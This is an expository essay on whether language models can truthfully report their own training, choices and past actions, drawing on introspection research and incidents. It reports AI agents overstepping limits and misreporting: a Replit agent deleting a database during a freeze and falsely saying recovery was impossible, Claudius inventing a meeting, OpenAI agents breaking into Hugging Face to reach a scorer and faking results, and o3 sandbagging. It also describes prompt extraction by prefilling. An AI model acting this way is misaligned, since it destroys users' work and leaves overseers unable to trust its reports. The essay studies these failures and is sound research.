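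In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. Although they did not train it to predict its new behaviour, its predictions matched that behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property in question.

The ability was narrow. Models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%).

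*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help other models predict what it will do. They helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering.

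### The sceptical reply

A model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it more closely. Lindsey describes work that raises this objection to Binder and colleagues. That work found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model gave no advantage beyond that similarity. The objection may also apply to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because the competing explanations in that paper came from other model families.

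Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions from an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4. When a model was given records of its own behaviour in related situations, its predictions correlated with its later behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. Models did no better with their own records than with another model's. Averaging how other models behaved, without consulting the model at all, reached 0.53.

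The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general. In a few tests, models behaved so similarly that there was little individual behaviour to know about, but in others they differed widely. Singh and colleagues found that models could not tell altered activations from an altered prompt, which is a further reason for doubt.

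However, a model can report accurately on itself without privileged access. If a user asks the cake model whether it would recommend 450°F, the model can answer by working out what temperature it would recommend, without examining its own activations. A model can also learn general patterns in its behaviour, as a person might learn from friends that they interrupt people. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. But he does not think these results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

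Training can improve a self-model of this kind. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a case where Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They used many experiments like this to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. They do not claim that the models used introspection, and their definition of an explanation excludes accounts of the training data behind a behaviour.

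### What privileged access could reveal about training

Binder and colleagues found that a retrained GPT-4o could often predict its new behaviour, but they did not ask it why its behaviour had changed.

Even with perfect access to its weights, a model could not always tell whether its developer meant to train it on false documents. Suppose one developer deliberately trains a model on false baking documents, and another collects the same documents by accident from a prank website. If the order of the documents and everything else about the training are the same, the two models end up with identical weights. They would give the same explanations with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between the two histories is exactly 1, and no explanation from either model could show whether the training was deliberate.

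Different training histories usually produce different weights, so the weights could retain some information about the past. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a trace of how recently a model had learned something. Suppose the cake model could report such a trace, and was nine times more likely to report learning the 450°F figure recently if later training had implanted it than if it had not. Such a report would raise the probability in the earlier example from 5% to about 32%. It would be evidence of when the model learned the figure, but a legitimate update to the model's knowledge could leave the same trace.

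If the sceptics are right, the cake model's explanation is an educated guess based on what it has read about language models. Such a guess can be sensible, but the user may already have relied on the same general knowledge when choosing the 5% starting figure. If so, the user should not count it again because the model has repeated it. An outside analyst with the training records would be in a better position than the model without them.

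A model with a good self-model could still name the right cause of its contradictory beliefs without introspection if its developers had trained it on an accurate account of its fine-tuning. The user's confidence in the explanation should then depend on how reliable that account was and whether the model repeated it correctly.

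## What models say about their own past

A user could ask the cake model about its past in several ways. "Where did you learn 450°F?" is about training, "Had you already settled on 450°F when you started the recipe?" is about an earlier choice in the same conversation, and "What temperature did you give me last week?" is about another session. The model can answer all three equally fluently, but it has quite different information to draw on for each.

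### Behaviour learned in training

Training changes a model's weights without recording how it changed them. The model can still report truthfully on its training by drawing on a description in its context, a text it has learned, or the behaviour that the training produced. Reports based on behaviour are the most useful to a developer who doesn't know exactly what a model has picked up. Fine-tuning examples usually show a behaviour without describing it, so a model that can name the behaviour with no examples in its context must be drawing on its weights.

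*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) discusses earlier work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make high-risk decisions. The models could later describe these habits without being shown examples. Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether such self-descriptions stay accurate when a model's behaviour changes twice.

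They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and relied on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in a much wider range of situations. They fine-tuned one group of models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned each model again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

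At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They took ten answers to each prompt and counted only the one GPT-4.1 scored as most harmful. They also asked each model to rate itself in four ways. In one, the model chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful". In another, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

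The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated themselves close to zero. The table gives the averages after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

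Across all 15 versions of the models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. General knowledge about language models can't explain this correlation, because it would have led a model to rate itself the same before and after fine-tuning.

The ratings were less reliable after the second round. The trivia models were then slightly more harmful than the models trained on insecure code alone, but rated themselves less than half as harmful. Most of this mismatch came from the two smaller model sizes, which kept much of their harmful behaviour while describing themselves as reformed. The smallest code model became slightly more harmful after training on secure code.

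A model that has learned to write hostile text may also call itself harmful because a hostile character would write that. The rating would then be another sample of the behaviour rather than a report on it. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their measures probably reflect one underlying state and are not independent. That may not matter to a developer looking for a warning sign. But the ratings cover only what the models are like now, and don't identify 800 wrong trivia answers as the cause.

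A model needs very little training to describe itself accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this ability with the smallest kind of low-rank adapter, a small set of added numbers that modifies a finished model. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour. However, the ability was specific to each domain, and different tasks had separate internal representations. A model that can describe one learned habit may therefore be unable to describe another.

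Models do not report most of the habits they learn in training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained Qwen3 models to have quirks such as introducing errors only when a user asks for a spelling correction. Without special training in self-report, the models described such behaviours less than 10% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, did no better than the smallest. The researchers also put 100 questions to a Llama model that others had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide that it did so. It reported 2 of its 52 implanted behaviours.

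Special training helped, but models reported their behaviours more readily than the history behind them. With it, the Llama model admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours but never said that it was trying to score well with a reward model, which was the aim connecting them. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with encrypted harmful requests. With the special training, seven of the nine could be identified at least once as having lost their refusals, but none mentioned the encryption. The researchers point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the fine-tuning had not taught the models to write.

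Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict how readily they would acquiesce, and each became far better at predicting this. But the fine-tuning also shifted how readily the models acquiesced, so they had learned to predict their earlier behaviour, which no longer quite matched their current behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring the behaviour again after fine-tuning and scoring the predictions against the new result.

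### The constitution that Claude recalled

A model is more likely to remember the wording of a text if it was trained to write that text. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message. Gizmodo reported that Claude listed several documents it had supposedly been given, including one called "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that one, Claude wrote out a long text about its own values and conduct.

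Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (quoted in Willison, 2025). SL stands for supervised learning, which here means fine-tuning on example texts. Askell added that what people had extracted was not always completely accurate, but that most of it was "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

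Claude had reproduced much of a text from its own training, largely correctly, though the text was nowhere in its context. Weiss had asked about the system message, and Claude presented the text as part of that message, when Anthropic had trained the text into the model's weights. A model can learn a document's words in order, as happens with a famous poem, and still have no record of learning them.

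The model's output also could not show where the document ended. Weiss used prefilling, and he later wondered how this method could tell him where the document began and ended. He also pointed out that he had access only to the finished Claude, so he could not check whether the model had known the text before its later training. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document, which it now called a constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

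Critics say Claude also recalled content that was never there. The extracted text gives erotic material as its first example of what a business using Claude may permit for its users, and it repeatedly mentions Anthropic's revenue. The critics say that neither is in the published constitution, and that the erotic example is implausible because Anthropic's terms of service prohibit such material.

They blame reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. If Claude drew on its memory of the document to produce an answer, a high score would also have strengthened that memory, mistakes included. Over many rounds, the remembered document could drift towards whichever version produced the best-scoring answers. This explanation fits how training works, but no experiment has tested it for the constitution.

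The comparison behind the charge is inconclusive because a passage missing from the published constitution may have been in the version used to train Opus 4.5. Askell said in December that the document was still changing, and Anthropic published it about seven weeks later. She also said that extractions are not always accurate, so Claude may have invented the passage instead. Only a copy of the earlier version could show which passages Claude invented and which Anthropic later deleted. Claude is no better able to tell, because its weights can make both accurately memorised and distorted sentences probable.

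### A secret choice that no one made

A model has more of a record of the current conversation than of its training, because the conversation's text and cached activations are both still available. If the model wrote down an earlier choice, it can use the text to report that choice. Most of the models in Wu's choice-blindness test passed by rereading their first answer. It is less clear what happens if the model never wrote its choice down.

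Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open models whose exact probabilities researchers can read. Each model saw ten options, numbered 0 to 9 with a two-digit value beside each number, and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". The test program wrote that reply itself, then added five yes-or-no questions about the secret and scripted answers to them. The answers to two of the questions ruled out every option except number 8, and the other three ruled out nothing.

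At six points in the game, from before the first question to after the last, Shkolnikov asked the model which option it had chosen. Each time, he restored the model to exactly the same state and measured how much probability it gave to each of the ten numbers. He compared the results with those from games in which the instructions included the secret at the start: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8."

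| What the context contained | What the models later reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A stated secret choice, number 8 | About 99.9% of the probability on number 8 |
| A choice the model had produced by sampling, written into the conversation | The model's own choice, in about 99% of cases |
| A stated secret choice and a reason for it | The stated reason |

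When the choice was in the context, the models could also report the value beside it instead of its number, and they were correct in all 160 cases.

The first row holds because, with its weights fixed, a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. The only randomness comes afterwards, when a program samples the next token from the model's probabilities.

Every game that reached "DONE" had the same text, and therefore the same internal state. If the model is later asked for its choice, it may answer 3 in one game and 7 in another. Nothing inside the model could have distinguished the two games before the question, so the difference arose when the program sampled the answer.

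This is why "I had picked 8" is an invented account in the first kind of game. The model did not settle on a number when it was told to, and produced the 8 only when it answered. Claiming to have picked 3 would have been equally false. By the last question, a model could also have deduced 8 from the conversation by elimination, but it still would not be remembering a choice.

In the second kind of game, the same sentence is true, at least in the sense that matters to the game. Number 8 was the secret before anyone asked, and a different number in the instructions would have produced a different answer. But Shkolnikov chose the number for the model. The sentence is fully true only when the model has sampled its own choice and that choice has stayed in the conversation.

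The models' reasons followed a similar pattern. Shkolnikov asked them to complete the sentence "I chose index N because". When they had been given a reason in advance, that 8 was an even-numbered option, they repeated it. When a choice had been sampled without a reason, they still gave a reason for whichever number had been sampled. A user could trust the number in such an explanation but not the reason.

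This result changes the interpretation of an earlier experiment. Luo and colleagues (2026) interrupted a similar game at several points to ask about a secret, and found that models' answers drifted over time. They interpreted the drift as a change in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov saw the same drift when there was no secret (one model answered 3, then 7, then 1, then 8), but the drift rate fell to essentially zero when the context contained one. The answers had drifted because nothing in the context determined them, so the drift does not show that a belief had changed.

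Models may still be able to keep a secret. Before answering, a model may already lean towards some options, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that a model can sometimes consult such a leaning afterwards. But the stored activations were also the same in every game, so they could contain a tendency to say 7 more often than 3, but not which number the model would choose in a particular game.

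The cake model's user could make the same mistake by asking whether it had already decided on 450°F when it began the recipe. Suppose the model gave 450 a probability of 0.6 just before writing the figure. "Yes, I had decided" would be an overstatement, since the model could easily have written 350. "I was already more likely to write 450" would be accurate, and after writing the figure, the model could say "I wrote 450" with certainty.

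A reasoning model could write "I'll take 8" in its chain of thought before replying "DONE", which Shkolnikov's scripted reply did not allow. The choice would then be real, and the model could report it for as long as that text remained in the context. If the service deleted the reasoning before the user asked, the model would have to produce a number on the spot. It might say 8 again without remembering the choice, because the same leaning could produce the same number twice.

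The study is a single-author preprint on two models of moderate size. The design made the spread of answers largely predictable, so how reliably the models kept an existing choice is more informative. Shkolnikov registered the plan for this experiment in advance and published his corrections. He withdrew one conclusion because the analysis behind it had matched records from the wrong conditions. In the corrected analysis, commands to override the secrecy changed the answers mainly when there was no secret to reveal.

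### Actions in earlier sessions

When a session ends, its context and activations are lost, and the weights are unchanged. The cake model therefore has no access to last week's recipe unless a program has saved it and loads it into the new context. The model could still say, "I probably recommended 450°F, because that is what I would recommend now," which would be a reasonable inference and often right. If it said, "I remember recommending 450°F," that would be an invented account even if the figure happened to be correct.

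Agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, depend heavily on saved notes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes one such agent. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, now a very old model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Anthropic gave it note-taking tools.

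On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, the company helping to run the experiment. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with the company.

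The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting with the security team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

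The invented meeting gave Claudius a cause for its earlier claims, an authority to vouch for that cause, and a reason to stop making them. Claudius had not attended any such meeting, and nobody had modified it. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The company notes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Claudius therefore had some basis for suspecting that it had been misled, although the story it told was baseless.

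Unlike the invention about Sarah, this one went into the notes. Shkolnikov's models put almost all of their probability on a choice because it was written in the context, and they could not check who had written it or why. A later session of Claudius that read about the meeting would have been in the same position. It could have described its notes accurately and still been wrong about the past. A saved record supports a truthful report only if the record was true when it was made.

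Giving a model an accurate record does not always prevent false answers either. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the same two models a 20-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether it contained more than five warnings. His sampling settings ruled out the wrong answer in most cases, but left it possible in 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. An agent asked how many orders it placed last week could give a false answer in the same way, even with a perfect log.

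Anthropic's account covers one strange episode with one agent, so it doesn't show how common such inventions are. Measuring that requires comparing what agents say they did with logs of what they did. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* offers a rougher count from the AI Village, a project in which several models pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, partly to promote a tool one of them had built for checking benefits eligibility. Most of the emails contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The models also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Because the count includes errors of every kind, it does not measure how often the agents made false claims about their own actions.

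Some false claims are about what a model did moments earlier. A user of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, recalled it claiming to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents that it had read in 36 seconds. The user did not regard this as a lie, because the model had nothing to gain from it; anyone waiting for an answer would be happier to hear that the reading had been quick. A person might well have spent a weekend on the same documents, and could have said so truthfully. On this view, o3 was filling in the details of a human worker's account, much as the Gemini model did when it claimed to have read its poem aloud. This is one user's anecdote about an old model, but it illustrates how an account of the past can be false without any sign that the model was trying to hide what happened.

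## Why invented accounts of the past are a safety concern

If the cake model invents a textbook to explain its oven temperature, the worst likely result is a burnt cake. An invented account matters more when a model runs software, answers the public or takes part in a safety test, because people may use it to decide what to repair and what to allow next. Two incidents from the summer of 2025 show what can happen when people ask a model to explain an event it was involved in.

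### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was experimenting with an AI agent from Replit, whose tools write and run code for users. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), it then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes.

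The agent's claim about recovery was false. The Stack quotes Replit's own guide, which describes a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes. According to The Stack, Lemkin seemed to believe the agent at first. But Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

The agent also gave a reason for its action. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking". In a fuller version in Analytics India Magazine, the agent said it panicked when it saw an empty database and assumed that its command would be safe. Human programmers often blame panic after such a mistake, and nothing in the published record shows that a similar state caused the agent's command. The explanation is probably an invented account of the past, but no one outside Replit can be sure without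 the agent's full records.

The false claim about recovery, by contrast, concerned what the platform could do, so Lemkin could check it by reading the guide or trying the feature. Much of what the public knows about the agent's words comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

### Grok's reasons for its own suspension

On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok what had happened. BOOM reports that Grok called a screenshot of the suspension "a fake". In other posts, Grok wrote that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and that "pro-Israel users" had flagged it for hate speech. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers.

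The screenshot answer was wrong, because the suspension was real. The Gaza answer may be right, since Grok had posted such claims shortly before. But X made its decision outside the model, so Grok could have had access to the reason only if someone had put it in its context or it had found it in a post. SpaceDaily's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, says no one gave an official explanation. Gizmodo reports that X blamed "inappropriate posts", which is too vague to show whether the Gaza answer was right.

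Some newspapers nevertheless gave a cause for the suspension. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) gives one in its headline but attributes it to Grok in the text. The subheading of South China Morning Post's *Musk’s Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza ‘genocide’ claims* stated as fact that an update had loosened Grok's filters and that its blunt replies about Gaza had triggered flags for hate speech. That story also came from AFP. The claim about flags matches one of Grok's own answers, so Grok may have been the source.

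### Five routes to harm

An invented account does harm when a person, or a later run of the model, acts on it. In the table, "documented" means a real system's false or unsupported account had the effect described at least once. "Argued" means the steps are plausible, but the support for them comes from reasoning or laboratory results.

| Route | From the account to the harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
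| Misdirected investigation | The model names a false cause. Engineers fix that, and the real fault remains. | Argued |
| False record | An auditor or reporter asks the model about its past and writes down the answer as a finding. | Documented in news reports, argued for safety audits |
| Imagined permission | The model produces a memory of an approval and does something that nobody allowed. | Argued |
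| Saved account | The account enters notes or training texts, and a later model reads it as fact. | Documented for notes, argued for training |
| Misplaced trust | The user believes the account and relies on the model more than the evidence justifies. | Documented for belief in one claim, argued for lasting trust |

Suppose the cake model's developers ask where it learned 450°F, and it names a pastry textbook. They find the book in the pretraining data, remove it and train the model again, but leave the 40,000 artificial documents in the fine-tuning set. The new model still recommends 450°F, and the developers have wasted the time and money they spent retraining it. Replit avoided this kind of mistake. According to Fortune, Masad announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These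 measures limit the damage whether or not anything like panic led to the deletion.

An auditor has more reason than a repair team to ask a model about its past, because a safety audit may need to establish what the developer trained the model to do. In studies by Shenoy and colleagues and by Vaugrante and colleagues, some models left out or played down unwanted behaviour they had learned in training. An auditor who relied on such answers would wrongly certify the model, although neither study followed a real audit that went wrong.

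The way an interviewer asks a question can also produce the answer. Lemkin pressed the Replit agent hard, even having it write an apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. Wu's experiment supports a narrower warning, since most models abandoned a choice when the researcher told them that the other option was better. A confession that an auditor gets by insisting is therefore weak evidence. A model's rating of its own mistake is weak evidence too. When prompted, the Replit agent rated the severity of its mistake at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware, but a rollback reversed the loss.

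Press coverage of the deletion shows how quickly people can mistake an agent's answer for a record. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the operation and that "the AI's own logs" confirmed this. A log is a record that a program makes automatically as events happen, but the claim that the data was gone for good was a statement by the agent, and it was wrong.

The imagined permission is potentially the most dangerous of the five because it can do harm even if no person believes it. An agent might reach a step that requires approval, such as deleting old customer files, and write "The manager approved this on Tuesday" because such steps usually follow an approval. It could then read its own sentence and delete the files. The Replit agent is not an example, since it acknowledged running its command without permission.

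Laboratory results make the mechanism believable. Shkolnikov's models treated a choice written in their context as their own, whoever had written it. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates models' misbehaviour, found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, deceived in one case to stay consistent with its previous behaviour, which the test had constructed for it. The researchers did not see this in the other models they studied.

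A false account lasts longer once a program saves it. The shop agent Claudius wrote a meeting that never happened into its notes. One developer who runs a language model with a stored memory describes a similar problem that began with an ordinary logging program. The program recorded a refusal that the model had never made, and the model then treated the refusal as its own memory and added details.

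An invented account could spread further through training data. If enough web pages repeat Grok's explanation of its suspension, a later model may learn it as fact and cite newspapers in support. One article would probably not be enough, since the models Slocum and colleagues trained usually needed thousands of documents, but news agencies supply the same story to many outlets. No one has traced a model's belief back to an earlier model's invented account of itself.

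The Replit case is also the closest to a documented case of misplaced trust. While Lemkin believed the agent, he had a reason not to try the feature that would restore his data, and a user who never tried it would have lost that data. This shows that he believed one statement, but not that he trusted the agent more because it had explained itself. He kept using Replit, and SFist reports that he credited "mega improvements" to the product.

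### How METR inferred the motives of OpenAI's agents

A much larger incident shows how investigators can study agents' motives without asking the agents to explain themselves afterwards. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) bases its account of the motives on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on a shared message board.

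The team could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Its answers would have been of limited use anyway, since a new session would have no memory of July.

The investigators still relied heavily on the agents' own words, but the agents had written them while they acted. A chain of thought that comes before an action cannot be an invented memory of it, though it may still omit or misdescribe what drove the action, as Jeripity Venkata's comparison of opposite answers suggests. Wijk and colleagues also note that the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even when they tried to disguise their actions. A search of the transcripts found no evidence that agents had doctored their reasoning to fool the test's scorer. About 7% of the transcripts did contain faked commands or results, all of them small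 tests that were easy to spot.

To sort the motives, the team had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could receive several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
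| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The models labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect these labels in detail, and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

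The models that did the reading also made mistakes. One reported confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. Another described an agent that had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, a different model excused the agent's conduct by suggesting that, as far as it knew, the owner might have approved. The team concluded that its picture of the agents' motives could be too charitable.

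### One sentence, three causes

SFist called the Replit agent's false statements an attempted cover-up, which implies a lie. But "The data cannot be recovered" could just as well express an honest false belief, like the cake model's 450°F, or be a confabulation. The agent could have written the same words in all three cases.

| Explanation | What would have been true of the Replit agent | Suitable remedy |
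|---|---|---|
| Honest false belief | It had learned that Replit could not restore databases, and would have told any user so. | Correct the belief, or put the current guide in the agent's context. |
| Confabulation | It had no information about recovery and wrote what people often say after such a loss. | Give it the list of checkpoints, and reward it for admitting when it does not know. |
| Lie | It had read about the rollback and denied it so that Lemkin would not use it. | Find out what encouraged the deception, and restrict the agent until then. |

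A developer who mistakes a confabulation for a lie may spend weeks looking for a hidden aim that does not exist. If the developer instead takes a lie for a confabulation, they may supply better documents, see the false statement disappear, and restore the agent's access to the live database even though its reason for lying remains.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why the distinction is hard to draw in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Each label depends on a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and Smith et al. argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label this confidently.

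One scale of deception comes from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and only this last kind of deception is strategic. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to the opossum, because the name triggers the answers and the model need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

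Changing an animal's circumstances can help researchers tell instinct from strategy. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines as if it needs to go outside, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doubts it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could test the Replit agent in a similar way, for example by showing it that the user already had the rollback guide open. An agent that was lying to prevent a rollback would have less reason to repeat the claim. But a confabulating agent might also drop the claim after seeing the guide, so one such test would not be enough to tell lying from confabulation.

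Prompts also make it harder to tell whether a model is lying. An instruction may lead a model to lie, or it may change what the model believes in that conversation, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is sincere. The model may also be playing a character who lies. Asking "Did you just lie?" does not solve these problems, because the reply is another self-report that needs the same interpretation.

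An incident from August 2026 shows that even a complete record can leave several explanations possible. The developer with the stored-memory system told it about a course she had finished. It replied that it had not known and had no memory of earlier conversations. Yet its context contained a sentence she had written about the course six days before, labelled as part of an earlier conversation. She searched 88 calls in which the system's context included stored memories and found only one such denial.

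She considered four explanations. The model may have overlooked a passage at the end of a long context. It may have taken "memory" to exclude text that a program had inserted. It may have repeated a stock phrase about having no memory, prompted by her remark "I don't know if you knew that". Or it may have had a reason to hide what it knew, which she thought the most interesting explanation and the least supported. Moving the passage might fix the first problem and renaming it might fix the second, but neither would stop a model from hiding what it knew. This is an anecdote about one reply, and she could not decide between the explanations.

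Experts can disagree about better-studied cases too. In the discussion of *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one researcher disputed that innocent explanations were enough to explain sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) by OpenAI's o3. He expected reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often in future, and urged as much caution in concluding that a model is merely confused as in concluding that it is misaligned. The authors replied that their evidence for an innocent explanation was reasonably compelling. They advise using several methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way, because investigators often have no record of the true motive to check against.

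### The objection that this is ordinary hallucination

A sceptic can say that invented accounts of a model's past don't need a special category. Models hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently, and their own past is one more subject they get wrong. The o3 user who heard about a weekend of reading was not misled for long. A careful overseer would check logs, training records and behaviour and give no weight to the model's story, so an invented account would waste some time but make no one less safe.

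Much of this is right. Predicting plausible text can produce both an invented meeting and an invented book title. Masad's repairs did not depend on what the agent said about panicking, Lemkin got his data back by ignoring the agent's advice, and METR's team worked from records made at the time. The Decoder reports that METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. No official investigation in these cases settled on the wrong cause by relying on a model's invented story.

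The objection is weaker as a description of how people behave. Lemkin runs a technology company and still seems to have believed the agent about his own data, and newspapers printed causes and consequences they could not independently confirm. Claims about a model's past are also harder to check than most hallucinations, such as a wrong length for the Nile. Usually only the developer can look up why an agent ran a command, and sometimes the developer has not kept the record.

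An overseer can refuse to believe anything an agent says about its past, but the agent may still be misled by its own invented accounts. It will read its notes at the start of the next session, and if they contain an approval that nobody gave, it can act on that approval before the overseer has seen anything to doubt.

Careful overseers may also depend on models even if they don't interview the one under suspicion. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. The three investigators had six days on site, used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis from the models. Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer substantially to those models and could not have done a similar investigation in that time without them. They found no specific case of a model lying in its analysis, but were not confident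 that they would have noticed one.

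## How an explanation can be tested and made more truthful

Suppose the cake model's explanation for recommending 450°F is that a pastry textbook in its training data did. Its developers can test this explanation rather than judge it by how it sounds. They can look for the textbook in the training records, retrain the model without it, or work out what the explanation implies about new requests and check whether the model behaves that way. The table shows what each result would mean.

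| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training records for a textbook that recommends 450°F. | The model could have learned the figure there. | If the records are complete, the textbook story is false. |
| Train the model again without the textbooks. | 450°F disappears, so the model needed the textbooks to learn it. | 450°F remains, so other texts were enough. The textbooks may still have contributed. |
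| Ask the model when it uses 450°F, and check its answer on 40 new requests. | The model has described its present behaviour accurately. | The description is wrong, or too vague to use. |

### Checking the records

The cake model's fine-tuning data probably does include imitation textbooks, but a developer who stopped searching after finding one could miss the thousands of other artificial documents that make the same claim. The developer could also test a saved copy of the model from before fine-tuning. If that copy always answers 350°F, fine-tuning must have introduced the other figure, whichever documents were responsible.

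A claim about an earlier action can be checked against a transcript or a log. If a program made the record at the time, and the model did not write it afterwards, it can settle whether the model recommended 450°F last week.

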